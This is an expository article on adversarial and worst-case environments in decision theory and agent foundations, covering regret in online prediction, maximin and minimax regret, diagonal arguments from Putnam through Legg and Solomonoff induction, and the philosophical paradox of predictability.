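# Adversarial and worst-case environments in decision theory and agent foundations

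## What is an adversarial environment?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything about its situation. Usually the unknown part does not depend on the agent's interests, as when the agent bets on a coin toss. In an adversarial environment, a designer, usually imaginary, chooses the environment's responses to make a given agent do badly. Such environments are used in statistics, computer science, philosophy and agent foundations, which is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they could reason. One small game illustrates most of the basic ideas.

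### A guessing game

In each of the game's T rounds, the agent guesses a bit, 0 or 1, and the environment then reveals the bit for that round. The agent's loss is its number of wrong guesses. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, gives the example of a learner who predicts each day whether it will rain tomorrow and finds out the next day.

The agent is the person or program that chooses or predicts. Its policy is the rule that turns the history so far into its next action. For an agent guessing bits, "always guess 0" is a policy, and so is "guess whichever bit has come up more often". The environment is also a rule, which turns the history and the agent's action into the next observation and payoff. It could be a list of bits written in advance or an opponent playing against the agent.

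The agent's loss is its number of mistakes, which is hard to interpret by itself. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) point out in *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning* that every policy gets exactly half the bits wrong on average over all 2^T possible sequences. A policy that does better than this on some sequences must do worse on others, so we can't rank policies if we treat all sequences alike.

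Theorists therefore measure regret, which is the agent's loss minus the loss of the best option in a stated comparison set. The simplest comparison set here has two members, "always guess 0" and "always guess 1". If the sequence contains n₀ zeros and n₁ ones, "always guess 0" errs n₁ times and "always guess 1" errs n₀ times, so

Regret = (the agent's mistakes) − min(n₀, n₁).

If an agent predicts ten bits, seven of which are 1s, and makes five mistakes, its regret is 2, because always guessing 1 would have made three mistakes.

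Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, justifies comparing the agent with a fixed guess by starting from an easier game, in which the agent guesses numbers between 0 and 1 and its loss is the squared error. If the numbers come from a fixed distribution, even somebody who knew that distribution would have an expected loss equal to its variance in every round, so it seems fair to subtract this unavoidable loss. When no distribution is assumed, the loss of the best single guess in hindsight can be subtracted instead. Orabona concedes that it is not clear that a single guess is the right competitor for an arbitrary sequence, but he keeps it because it is simple and still useful. He counts the agent as winning if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average gap per round shrinks towards zero.

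If an adversary runs the environment, it can wait for each guess and announce the opposite bit, so the agent makes T mistakes in T rounds. Always guessing the more common bit would have led to at most T/2 mistakes, so the regret is at least T/2 and grows linearly with T. Shalev-Shwartz credits this argument to the information theorist Thomas Cover.

### Two readings of "worst case"

Sometimes the adversary is a real opponent with aims. Shalev-Shwartz mentions spam filtering, where senders adapt to the filter. Rakhlin and Sridharan describe the "mind reading machines" that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the 1950s to play matching pennies, a game in which one side tries to predict the other's bits. By some accounts, the machine predicted untrained human players better than half the time, which was possible only because people are bad at producing random sequences.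 So even a real opponent's best effort may be far from the worst possible sequence.

More often, the adversary is a way of saying "for every environment in this class", and there is no real opponent. In *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994) studied algorithms that must answer each request before seeing the next, such as the one a computer uses to decide what to keep in its fast memory. They wrote that, because they wanted good performance on every sequence of requests, one can think of the sequence as coming from an adversary. "The agent loses at most B against the adversary" means the same as "the agent loses at most B in every environment of the class", because the largest loss is at most B exactly when every loss is. A bound of this kind is a worst-case guarantee.

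The two readings raise different questions. With a real opponent, it matters what the opponent wants and what it can find out. A spammer wants people to read the message and does not care how many errors the filter makes on other mail, so assuming the spammer wants to maximize the filter's errors overstates the threat. With the device, motives are irrelevant. What matters is whether the class contains the situations the agent will actually meet, and whether it is so wide that no useful guarantee could cover all of it. A guarantee about every environment in a class does not depend on nature being hostile, so the serious objection to it is that the class is too wide.

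### What the adversary knows

An adversary in the guessing game may have more or less information about the agent. Three levels matter:

- An oblivious adversary knows the agent's policy but must fix the whole sequence before the game starts.
- An adaptive adversary knows the policy and also sees the agent's past guesses before it sets the next bit.
- The strongest adversary sees the agent's current guess as well, including the result of any coin the agent has just tossed.

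If the policy is deterministic, the differences disappear, because the oblivious adversary can compute every guess in advance. It finds the policy's first guess, writes down the opposite bit, feeds that bit back into the policy to find the second guess, and continues to round T. The agent will get every bit wrong, even though the adversary fixed the whole list before the first round. This is the simplest diagonal construction, a proof method that runs the agent's own rule and then does the opposite of what the rule outputs.

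Randomizing changes this. If the agent guesses 1 with probability p, it errs with probability p when the true bit is 0 and 1 − p when it is 1. Shalev-Shwartz writes both cases as |p − y|, where y is the true bit. If the agent guesses by tossing a fair coin, p is 1/2 and the expected loss is 1/2 whichever bit the adversary picks. An oblivious adversary knows that the agent will toss a coin but not how it will land. An adaptive adversary has seen the earlier tosses, but they don't help it predict the next one. Only an adversary that sees the current toss can still answer each guess with its opposite, so randomizing doesn't help against it.

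| What the adversary knows | Mistakes of a deterministic policy, at worst | Expected mistakes of a fair coin, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | T | T/2 |
| The policy and past guesses | T | T/2 |
| The policy, past guesses and the current guess | T | T |

Ben-David and colleagues describe two adaptive adversaries, both of which see only past answers. The "online" one must serve its own requests as it goes along, while the "offline" one serves them at the end, in the best way that hindsight allows. Ben-David and colleagues prove that randomizing adds nothing against the offline one: if some randomized algorithm achieves a given level of performance against every such adversary, then some deterministic algorithm does too. Despite appearances, this is consistent with the middle row, because the losses are fixed at different times. In their games, the loss depends on the whole series of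 requests and answers, so a later request can increase the loss from an earlier answer. In the guessing game, each round's loss is final before the next round begins. Whether randomizing helps depends on whether the adversary sees the result of a coin toss before or after it fixes the loss from that toss.

Regret can also be misleading when the adversary is adaptive. In one environment, for example, the first bit is 0, and the later bits are all 0 if the agent's first guess is 0 but are decided by coin tosses if its first guess is 1. An agent that guesses 1 for a thousand rounds will get about 500 wrong. Always guessing 0 would have done about as badly on the bits that actually appeared, so the agent's regret is small. But an agent that had guessed 0 from the start would have made no mistakes, because the later bits would have been different. The first guess of 1 was a trap, an action whose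 bad consequences the agent cannot undo, and ordinary regret does not account for it.

For such reasons, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the standard definition of regret is inadequate when the adversary can react to the agent. Their replacement, policy regret, compares the agent's performance with what it would have achieved by acting differently from the start, taking into account how the adversary would have reacted. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) goes further and claims that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. That seems right for environments like the one above. When the guarantee concerns fixed sequences of bits, the two measures agree because nothing reacts to the agent.

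### Maximin and minimax regret

The adversary, so far used only to score policies, can also help an agent choose between options when it has no probabilities to work with. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, showed that a statistical decision problem can be treated as the kind of zero-sum two-person game that John von Neumann had analysed, in which each side's gain is the other's loss. The decision maker treats nature as the opponent and plays safe by assuming the worst of it. This is the origin of maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best.

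In a 1951 review of Wald's book, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed judging each option instead by how far it falls short of the best option for the actual state. This shortfall is called regret, and the minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. According to Orabona's historical notes, Savage thought the word "regret" was too emotionally charged, and the name seems to come from Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), an axiomatic study of criteria for such decisions.

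The two rules can disagree even when there are only two options. Option A yields 1 in either state, while option B yields 0 in one state and 10 in the other.

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Worst payoff | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin picks A, since 1 is a better worst payoff than 0. Minimax regret picks B, since its largest regret is 1, compared with 9 for A. Maximin would still pick A if B's good payoff rose from 10 to a million. A central objection to maximin, according to Puppe and Schlag (2006), is that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Minimax regret responds to the size of the stakes. With B's good payoff at 10, it picks B until B's bad payoff falls to −8, where both options have a largest regret of 9.

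Minimax regret has its own oddity, which is that adding a third option can reverse the choice between the first two even when the third isn't chosen. Suppose option C pays 12 in state 1 and −5 in state 2. The best available payoff in state 1 is now 12, so A's regret there rises to 11 and B's to 12. The largest regrets become 11 for A, 12 for B and 15 for C, so the rule switches from B to A. Maximin avoids this reversal because it judges each option only by its own payoffs.

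In the guessing game, the same disagreement separates an agent that learns from one that never does. If the adversary cannot see the current toss, guessing with a fair coin guarantees T/2 expected mistakes on every sequence. By the averaging argument of Rakhlin and Sridharan, any policy that beats T/2 on one sequence must do worse than T/2 on another, so maximin, applied to expected loss, picks only the fair coin. On a sequence of a thousand ones, that agent is still wrong about half the time, for a regret of about 500. A policy that tilts its coin towards the bit that has been more common can keep its regret growing more slowly than T on every sequence, although it makes slightly more than T/2 expected mistakes on some of them. This is a good reason for learning theorists to state their guarantees in terms of regret. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*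 (2021) defines the optimal regret for a prediction problem as the regret of the best learner against its worst adversary.

### What theorists use adversaries for

Theorists use adversarial environments to prove that something is impossible, to define how an agent should act, and to test agents. Cover's argument is an impossibility proof. For each deterministic policy, some sequence defeats it in every round, so no deterministic policy can always keep its regret low. Maximin is an early example of using an adversarial environment to define how an agent should act. A recent example is infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses describe only part of the world, in which an adversary called Murphy picks the worst outcome that a hypothesis permits.

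An adversary can also serve to test forecasts. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) describes a game in which Forecaster issues randomized probability forecasts, a random number generator draws the actual forecast from them, and Sceptic looks for serious disagreement between the forecasts and what happens. Forecaster wins if Sceptic finds none, or if Forecaster can discredit the random number generator.

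## How can an environment defeat any given predictor?

The diagonal construction from the guessing game defeats any deterministic predictor. The environment runs a copy of the predictor on the history so far, outputs the bit that the predictor didn't guess, adds that bit to the history and repeats. This is a nemesis environment, which is an environment built from one particular agent's policy to defeat that agent.

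### A worked example

Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when the counts are equal.

| Round | History | Counts | Guess | Environment's bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | equal | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | more 1s | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | equal | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | more 1s | 1 | 0 |

The counts are equal again after every second round, so the environment produces 1010... forever. In a thousand rounds, the predictor makes a thousand mistakes. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would have led to 500 mistakes, so the regret is 500.

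A predictor called "alternate", which guesses 1 first and afterwards the opposite of the last bit, perfectly predicts the sequence that defeats the majority predictor. But an environment can defeat "alternate" too, by outputting 0000.... "Alternate" guesses 1 first and again after every 0, so it is always wrong. The majority predictor never errs on this sequence.

The same loop also defeats any deterministic combination of these predictors. For example, if the combination follows whichever predictor has made fewer mistakes so far, and the majority predictor when they are tied, the loop produces a sequence that begins 110001. Adding more predictors to the pool changes the nemesis sequence but does not eliminate it.

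### Putnam's argument against Carnap

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the diagonal construction against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted to define a "degree of confirmation", a measure of how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) sets out the dispute in terms of sequences in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. We examine objects one by one and write 1 if an object has a certain property and 0 if it doesn't. A method like Carnap's gives a probability to every finite string of bits, and so to each possible next bit.

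Putnam argued that an adequate method for predicting a sequence of bits should meet two conditions. First, if the bits follow a computable rule (one a program could carry out), then after enough observations the method's probability that the next bit will obey the rule should rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the method should itself be computable, at least in a weak sense, since otherwise it would hardly count as a method.

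No computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. Given any such method, an environment can compute the probability the method assigns to the next bit being 1, then output 0 if that probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, but the method never assigns the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Putnam concluded that there could be no "cleverest possible" learning machine.

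One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He held that existing inductive methods could establish it, so any adequate reconstruction of them should be able to as well. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the next bit depends on a fixed number of bits immediately before it.

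Carnap's restriction blocks the argument, at least for deterministic laws. A computable predictor can go through a list of all finite-span laws and always use the first one that fits the data so far. It drops each false law at that law's first mistake, so it makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that obeys a law on the list. This predictor also has a nemesis sequence, but that sequence cannot obey any finite-span law, because the predictor would have learned that law. Whether the class of finite-span laws is wide enough remains in dispute.

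Putnam thought that scientists escape his argument because they rely on theories that people propose along the way. They accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the past data, and if somebody ever proposes the true one, they end up accepting it. Sterkenburg argues that this gives them no advantage over Carnap's methods, and he seems to be right. If a computable rule determines which hypotheses are proposed and in what order, the whole procedure is another computable predictor, and some environment defeats it too. If nothing determines the proposals, Putnam has described a general type of method, and he should compare it with the general type to which Carnap's methods belong.

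### How complex is the defeating sequence?

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses Kolmogorov complexity to show that some of the sequences that defeat a simple predictor are not enormously complicated. Putnam's proof would matter less if they all were. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence ω, written K(ω), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. An endless string of zeros has very low complexity. A million coin tosses followed by endless zeros will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, since a program can hardly do better than list the tosses. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence, because a program can include a translator.

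A predictor p is also a program, so it has a complexity K(p). Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counts a predictor as learning a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on.

His basic lemma is that for every computable predictor p there is a computable sequence ω on which p is wrong at every step, with

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on p. The proof is the loop at the start of this section. To print ω, we take the shortest program for p and add the instructions for running it and flipping its output. Those instructions have the same length whatever p is, so simple predictors fail on simple sequences.

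A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. "Always guess 0" learns the million coin tosses followed by zeros, for example. So it is natural to hope for a short program that learns every sequence up to some much higher complexity n. Legg proves that there is none:

- Suppose p learns every computable sequence of complexity n or less.
- By the lemma, some computable sequence ω defeats p at every step, so p does not learn ω.
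- Therefore K(ω) is greater than n.
- But K(ω) is at most K(p) + c, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

A predictor that learns everything up to a complexity of a million bits must therefore be about a million bits long itself.

Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this length is enough. His predictor runs all programs of length n or less and copies one whose output matches the history. Some of these programs print a few bits and then run silently for ever, and no general procedure can identify them, so the predictor might wait for ever for the next bit. Legg avoids this by building in the number h of these programs that print infinite sequences. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then copies bit k + 1 from a program whose first k bits match the history, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several.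 Once k is large enough, only the h programs that print for ever get that far, and any two of them that print different sequences have already differed within the first k bits, so every guess from then on is right. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), writing it into the predictor takes about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so the complexity needed is n plus a small logarithmic term.

This proves that the predictor exists without giving a way to find h. Legg also shows that every consistent formal system that can express such claims has a limit m. For n above m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n. He estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system.

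A predictor that randomizes its guesses does only a little better. If it guesses 1 with probability 0.7, the environment cannot foresee the guess, but it can simulate the predictor, estimate the probability and output 0, so the predictor is right with probability 0.3. By always outputting the bit it estimates to be the less likely guess, the environment holds any randomized predictor's accuracy to about one half or less. Accuracy can slightly exceed one half because the estimate can pick the wrong bit, but an accurate estimate does so only when the two probabilities are nearly equal. Legg credits the statistician A. P. Dawid with an earlier version of this point, that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequence. A predictor that is right half the time can still have low regret, however, and some randomized learners have good regret bounds.

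The result also depends on how much computing the environment can do. A predictor with vastly more computing power than its environment can eventually learn what the environment does. Legg describes one fixed, short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2^n steps. At each point it runs all programs of length up to n for 2^(n+1) steps and copies the first whose output matches the history. Any sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore exceed the time limit again and again, and Legg concludes that the sequences that only complex predictors can learn are practically impossible to compute. But no real predictor could carry out 2^n steps either. An environment needs only slightly more computing power than a predictor to defeat it, because it can run the predictor once for each new bit and output the opposite. If the predictor is fast, this environment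 is nearly as fast.

### Solomonoff induction

By Legg's lemma, a predictor that learns every computable sequence must be incomputable. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known example in 1964. His predictor uses M(x), the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when its program is a sequence of random coin tosses. A ten-bit program whose output begins with x contributes 2^−10 to M(x), so shorter programs contribute more. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1.

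Its guarantee is easy to derive for a sequence printed by a program of k bits. That program alone makes M(x) at least 2^−k for every initial part x of the sequence. If the predictor's loss in each round is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the actual bit, its losses over x add up to at most −log₂ M(x), which is at most k. This bound holds however long the sequence runs, so the probability assigned to the correct bit must tend to 1. Similarly, if the bits are drawn from any computable probability distribution, the predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

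The loop still produces a nemesis for M by picking, at each step, a bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. But no program can print that sequence, because M learns to predict every sequence that a program can print. Solomonoff induction therefore seems to escape Putnam's argument by dropping the requirement that the method be computable.

Leonid Levin's mathematical version of the theory appears to achieve more. Some programs print a few bits and then no more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function that allows this shortfall a semimeasure. M is also semi-computable, meaning a program can approximate M(x) from below with estimates that never decrease, although nobody can tell how far they are from the true value. M belongs to the class of all semi-computable semimeasures, and its total loss exceeds that of any other member by at most a constant. So M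 is a universal method for its own class, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible for computable methods.

A numbered list can include every program without contradiction because some programs never halt. Suppose we have such a list and define g(i) as one more than the output of program i on input i. If every program always halted, g would be computable but differ from every program on the list, which is a contradiction. If programs may run forever, g can be program k on the list, as long as it never halts on input k.

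Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the escape fails once we look at predictions. A predictor has to state the probability of the next bit, which is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Estimates of the top and bottom of this fraction both rise over time, so estimates of the ratio can go either way. He proves that the predictions are not semi-computable:

- Suppose they were, so that a program could approximate them from below.
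- Consider strings of 1s of growing length, and search for one after which the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search must succeed, because 1111... is computable and the predictor learns it.
- Write down that string, followed by a 0.
- Continue with 1s again until the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, write another 0, and so on.

Every search ends, so the resulting sequence is computable. But the predictor assigns probability less than 1/2 to each of the sequence's infinitely many 0s, so it fails to learn the sequence. This contradicts the fact that the predictor learns every computable sequence.

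The predictions are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that may rise and fall but eventually settle on the right value. Sterkenburg points out that the original diagonal argument also rules out a universal predictor among all limit-computable ones, if we give the environment an oracle, an imaginary device that determines which programs halt. The same thing happens at each higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable methods.

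Approximating Solomonoff's predictor does not avoid the problem, because anyone who does so must at some point stop refining the estimate and announce a prediction. The rule for when to stop has to be computable, or nobody could follow it. The result is therefore a computable predictor, and some computable environment defeats it.

Sterkenburg accepts that no computable sequence defeats Solomonoff's own predictor, but he rejects the claim that this predictor is the best of all possible methods, because its predictions are harder to compute than the standard for a possible method allows. This seems right, though someone who never meant to run the predictor could still use it as an idealization. Sterkenburg doubts even that use, because the ideal doesn't tell us which computable approximation to prefer. He thinks it is more helpful to ask what assumptions a given learning method makes, and he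 connects this lesson with the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning.

### Learning the predictable bits

A sequence can be partly predictable even when an adversary controls the rest. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. They remark that any child would soon notice the pattern. But Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply if no program can generate the odd bits. The same problem arises in classification, where a simple rule may connect images of letters with their labels even though no simple rule generates the images.

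Lattimore and colleagues show that the predictor learns such patterns if we first normalize it by rescaling its two probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a computable rule predicts the next bit at infinitely many positions, abstains at the others, and is always right when it predicts. Then the normalized predictor's probability for the correct bit at the predicted positions tends to 1, whatever the other bits are.

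The proof compares the programs that obey the rule with those that break it. Because the rule is computable, we can watch each program's output and cut it off at the first bit that breaks the rule. Each rule-breaking program then prints one string and stops. As the history grows, such programs make up a vanishing share of the total weight of the programs that produce it, so the wrong bit's probability goes to zero.

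Without normalization, the predictor can fail even on the repeated bits. The proof uses a variant of the diagonal construction. It fixes a number n, approximates M from below, and whenever one of the two possible next bits reaches a weight above 2^−n, it appends the other bit. Each step gives up at least 2^−n of the available weight, so the process must stop, and it stops at a string z whose two continuations both have tiny weights. But z has a short description as the output of this process for n, so its own weight is much larger. M therefore assigns nearly all its probability to the output ending at z. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together for growing n and double each bit, which produces a sequence on which M's probability for the repeated bit keeps falling below some constant less than 1. The failure is mild because the missing probability is assigned to the output ending,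 and the correct bit is still the more likely of the two in the long run.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply these results to agents that act. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans its actions using a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats its own actions and percepts as a single sequence to predict. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, the set of environments it considers, so that class does not contain the process that generates the history (the non-realizable case). Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as the arbitrary bits, as if an adversary had chosen them, and the percepts as the bits to learn.

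In the simplest environment, each percept copies the action before it. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that the unnormalized predictor gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. The normalized predictor learns any deterministic environment in their class, whatever the actions, provided the interaction never ends. They caution that joint AIXI may never choose the actions that cause the failure, so the negative result does not show that the agent would behave badly.

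Both papers leave open the stochastic case, in which the rule gives only a probability for the selected bit, such as "1 with probability 0.7". The proof for deterministic rules cuts a program off at the first bit that breaks the rule, but no single bit breaks a stochastic rule. Lattimore and colleagues expected this case to need a different approach, and Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result probably doesn't extend to it.

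*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a stochastic version for a different predictor. A reflective oracle answers questions about the probable output of programs that can use the same oracle, and it may answer at random in borderline cases. These random answers remove the diagonal contradiction. Suppose an environment queries the oracle on whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The predictor can assign exactly 1/2, and the oracle can answer at random. The environment then behaves like a fair coin, so 1/2 is the correct forecast. The class of programs with such an oracle contains its own universal predictor, whose forecasts are computable with the oracle.

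Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that uses the rule's probabilities where the rule applies and the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. This hypothesis belongs to the predictor's class, so the predictor's total loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a constant. Since the two differ only on the bits where the rule applies, the predictor's forecasts on those bits must converge to the rule's probabilities, with probability 1. The expected number of those forecasts that miss the rule's probability by more than ε is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²), where K is the length of the rule's shortest description and C is a constant. Kusum notes that the question is still open for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor. The proof does not carry over directly, because that predictor's forecasts are only limit-computable and a hypothesis that copies them may fall outside its class.

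## Could a device that falsifies every prediction about it exist?

The nemesis environments of the previous section are programs, but one can also build them as physical objects. Suppose a box has a red light and a green light. Someone types in a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. The box is easy to build and can be deterministic, meaning that its earlier state and the laws of nature allow only one outcome. But in a deterministic world, a predictor that knew all the laws and the whole state of the world, and could calculate without limit, should never be wrong. The paradox of predictability is the puzzle of what happens when such a predictor has to type its prediction into the box.

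A device that falsifies every prediction it receives about itself can exist, but it cannot falsify predictions that never reach it. Philosophers disagree about what follows from this.

### Scriven's avoider

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a version in which nobody announces the prediction. A predictor uses some information to infer what another person, the avoider, will choose. The avoider knows what information the predictor has and can work out what it implies before choosing.

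The avoider also wants to be unpredictable. Scriven requires that the value of surprising the predictor exceed the largest difference in value between the options. If coffee is worth 10 to the avoider and tea is worth 3, a surprise must be worth more than 7. Otherwise the avoider would choose coffee even if the predictor had foreseen it, and the prediction would come true.

Suppose the information correctly implies that the avoider will choose coffee. The avoider can draw the same inference, so they know that the predictor expects coffee, and they choose tea. This contradicts the assumption that the prediction was correct. Scriven concludes that the information, however complete, either contains a falsehood or implies no prediction. He thinks determinism survives, since we can still explain the choice afterwards, but doesn't imply predictability even in principle. He adds that a computer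 could play the avoider's part.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), report that people often respond by telling the predictor to reverse its prediction. This doesn't help, because the avoider duplicates the predictor's final prediction, however many reversals came before it.

Their own objection is that Scriven's argument requires both the predictor and the avoider to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider's calculation will produce, while the avoider's calculation duplicates the predictor's. The more calculation one side can do, the more the other side needs. Suppose, for illustration, that each can finish only if it can do more steps than the other. A predictor with a million steps succeeds against an avoider with 900,000 and fails against one with 1,100,000. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than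 the other.

If the predictor finishes but the avoider doesn't, the prediction is right. If the predictor doesn't finish, it fails for lack of resources, which has no bearing on predictability in principle. Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some avoider it can't predict, but Scriven wanted a single avoider that no predictor could predict. The diagonal construction has the same limitation, since no single computable sequence defeats every predictor.

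Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider may calculate for as long as it needs before choosing. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then do the same, and neither would ever stop. They deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle. Their objection seems to succeed against Scriven's version.

### Announced predictions

The objection doesn't affect the box with two lights, which receives the prediction and does no calculation. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, analyse a case of this sort. One system must print a prediction P, either 0 or 1, at a set time. A second system reads it and later performs an action A, which is always the opposite bit, so A = 1 − P. The prediction is right only if P = A, which would require P = 1 − P, and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that equation. Extra knowledge or speed therefore can't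 make the prediction right.

The predictor may still be able to work out the outcome. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it finds no solution. Anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can work out that A will be 1. But if the predictor printed 1, A would be 0. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, points out that a predictor may hold the right answer in its memory but be unable to reveal it without making it wrong.

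Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing external from embedded predictability. An external predictor stands outside the universe, so its prediction, P*, affects nothing. The initial state and the laws fix P and A, and the external predictor can always set P* equal to A. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, and its prediction, P, is a physical event. The initial state and the laws already fix P and A, so requiring P = A adds a third equation without a third unknown, and there may be no solution. On this view, Scriven was wrong to say that the information must contain a falsehood or imply nothing. The information implies what the avoider will do, but the embedded predictor can't turn it into a correct announcement.

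This diagnosis is right about the box, but the predictor doesn't have to be outside the universe. A bystander who sees somebody type "red" can write "green" on a piece of paper and be right, because the written prediction doesn't influence the device. Rummens and Cuypers acknowledge that people inside the universe can often ignore the influence of their predictions on what they predict. Calculating Jupiter's orbit, for example, has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but far too little to matter. Rummens later suggested that the notion of an external predictor is so poorly defined that philosophers should probably drop it.

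### What the device needs

For the device to falsify a prediction, several conditions must hold:

- The device must receive the prediction or be able to compute it. If it can do neither, a predictor that keeps its prediction secret can be right. Keeping a prediction secret may take more than silence, though. Scriven's example is an insurance agent who rejects a bad driver's application. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident, and may take more care.
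- If the device computes the prediction, it must be able to finish the calculation. Otherwise Lewis and Richardson's objection applies, and the predictor can succeed by doing more calculation than the device can match.
- The device must have time to respond. Rummens and Cuypers note that a fast enough predictor could wait until the device can no longer react. It would then be right, but it would hardly be predicting. They therefore fix the time of the prediction well before the action.
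- The device must be able to do the opposite, and its rule must make it do so. A box with a broken green light can't falsify "red". Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist" device that always does what the prediction says, so that every prediction comes true.
- The device must have more options than the number of different predictions it has to falsify. If one predictor types "red" and another types "green", one of them will be right.

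Scriven proposed a test of whether a person can act against any prediction. Someone announces a guess about whether the person will turn his head left or right, and the person turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the person has almost certainly acted against at least one prediction the psychologist would have made.

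### Does the paradox count against determinism?

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. To calculate the future, the predictor would need the total state of the universe at some time. In Newtonian physics, any list of known events is compatible with some further object whose force would change the outcome, so the predictor would also have to know that its list was complete. In special relativity, no signal travels faster than light. If the box acts one minute after the prediction, a signal that was 30 light-seconds away at the moment of the prediction can reach the box in time to affect it, even though the predictor could not have received that signal before making the prediction.

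These limits apply to all prediction, so they don't explain what is special about the box. We can predict simple machines very well without knowing the total state of the universe, and the box would falsify the announcement even if no distant signal arrived. Ismael's other explanation, that a prediction can interfere with the event it describes, is more helpful. When this happens, no further information about the past will make the prediction right. Suppose we ask a computer, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" Neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, whatever the computer knows. If we ask instead, "What answer are you about to display?", any answer it displays will be correct.

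In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know the total state, since it could make a lucky guess. If the guess is right and the predictor calculates correctly, its announcement should be right too, but the box will still falsify it. Dorst finds it mysterious that a device in the future could prevent a correct guess about the past. He explains this with a Humean view of laws of nature, on which the laws summarize everything that ever happens rather than making it happen. The box's behaviour is part of what the laws summarize, so a predictor whose announcement turns out false must have been wrong about the laws. Dorst acknowledges that this solution also requires facts about the future not to exist yet, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

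There seems to be a simpler explanation. Even if the predictor guesses the past correctly, it still has to calculate what will happen. The calculation must take account of its own result, because the result goes into the box, and neither possible result is correct. The calculation must therefore fail, so we don't need to suppose that anything stops the predictor from guessing the past correctly.

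Victor Gijsbers also attributes the problem to prediction that has to take account of itself. Takács reports in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Gijsbers derives the paradox from Alan Turing's theorem on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers has found a case in which this undecidability is essential, but denies that it underlies every case. The box supports Rummens, because once we know that the predictor prints 0 by default, we can easily calculate what both machines will do. The box and Turing's proof both use the diagonal construction, but everything about the box is computable.

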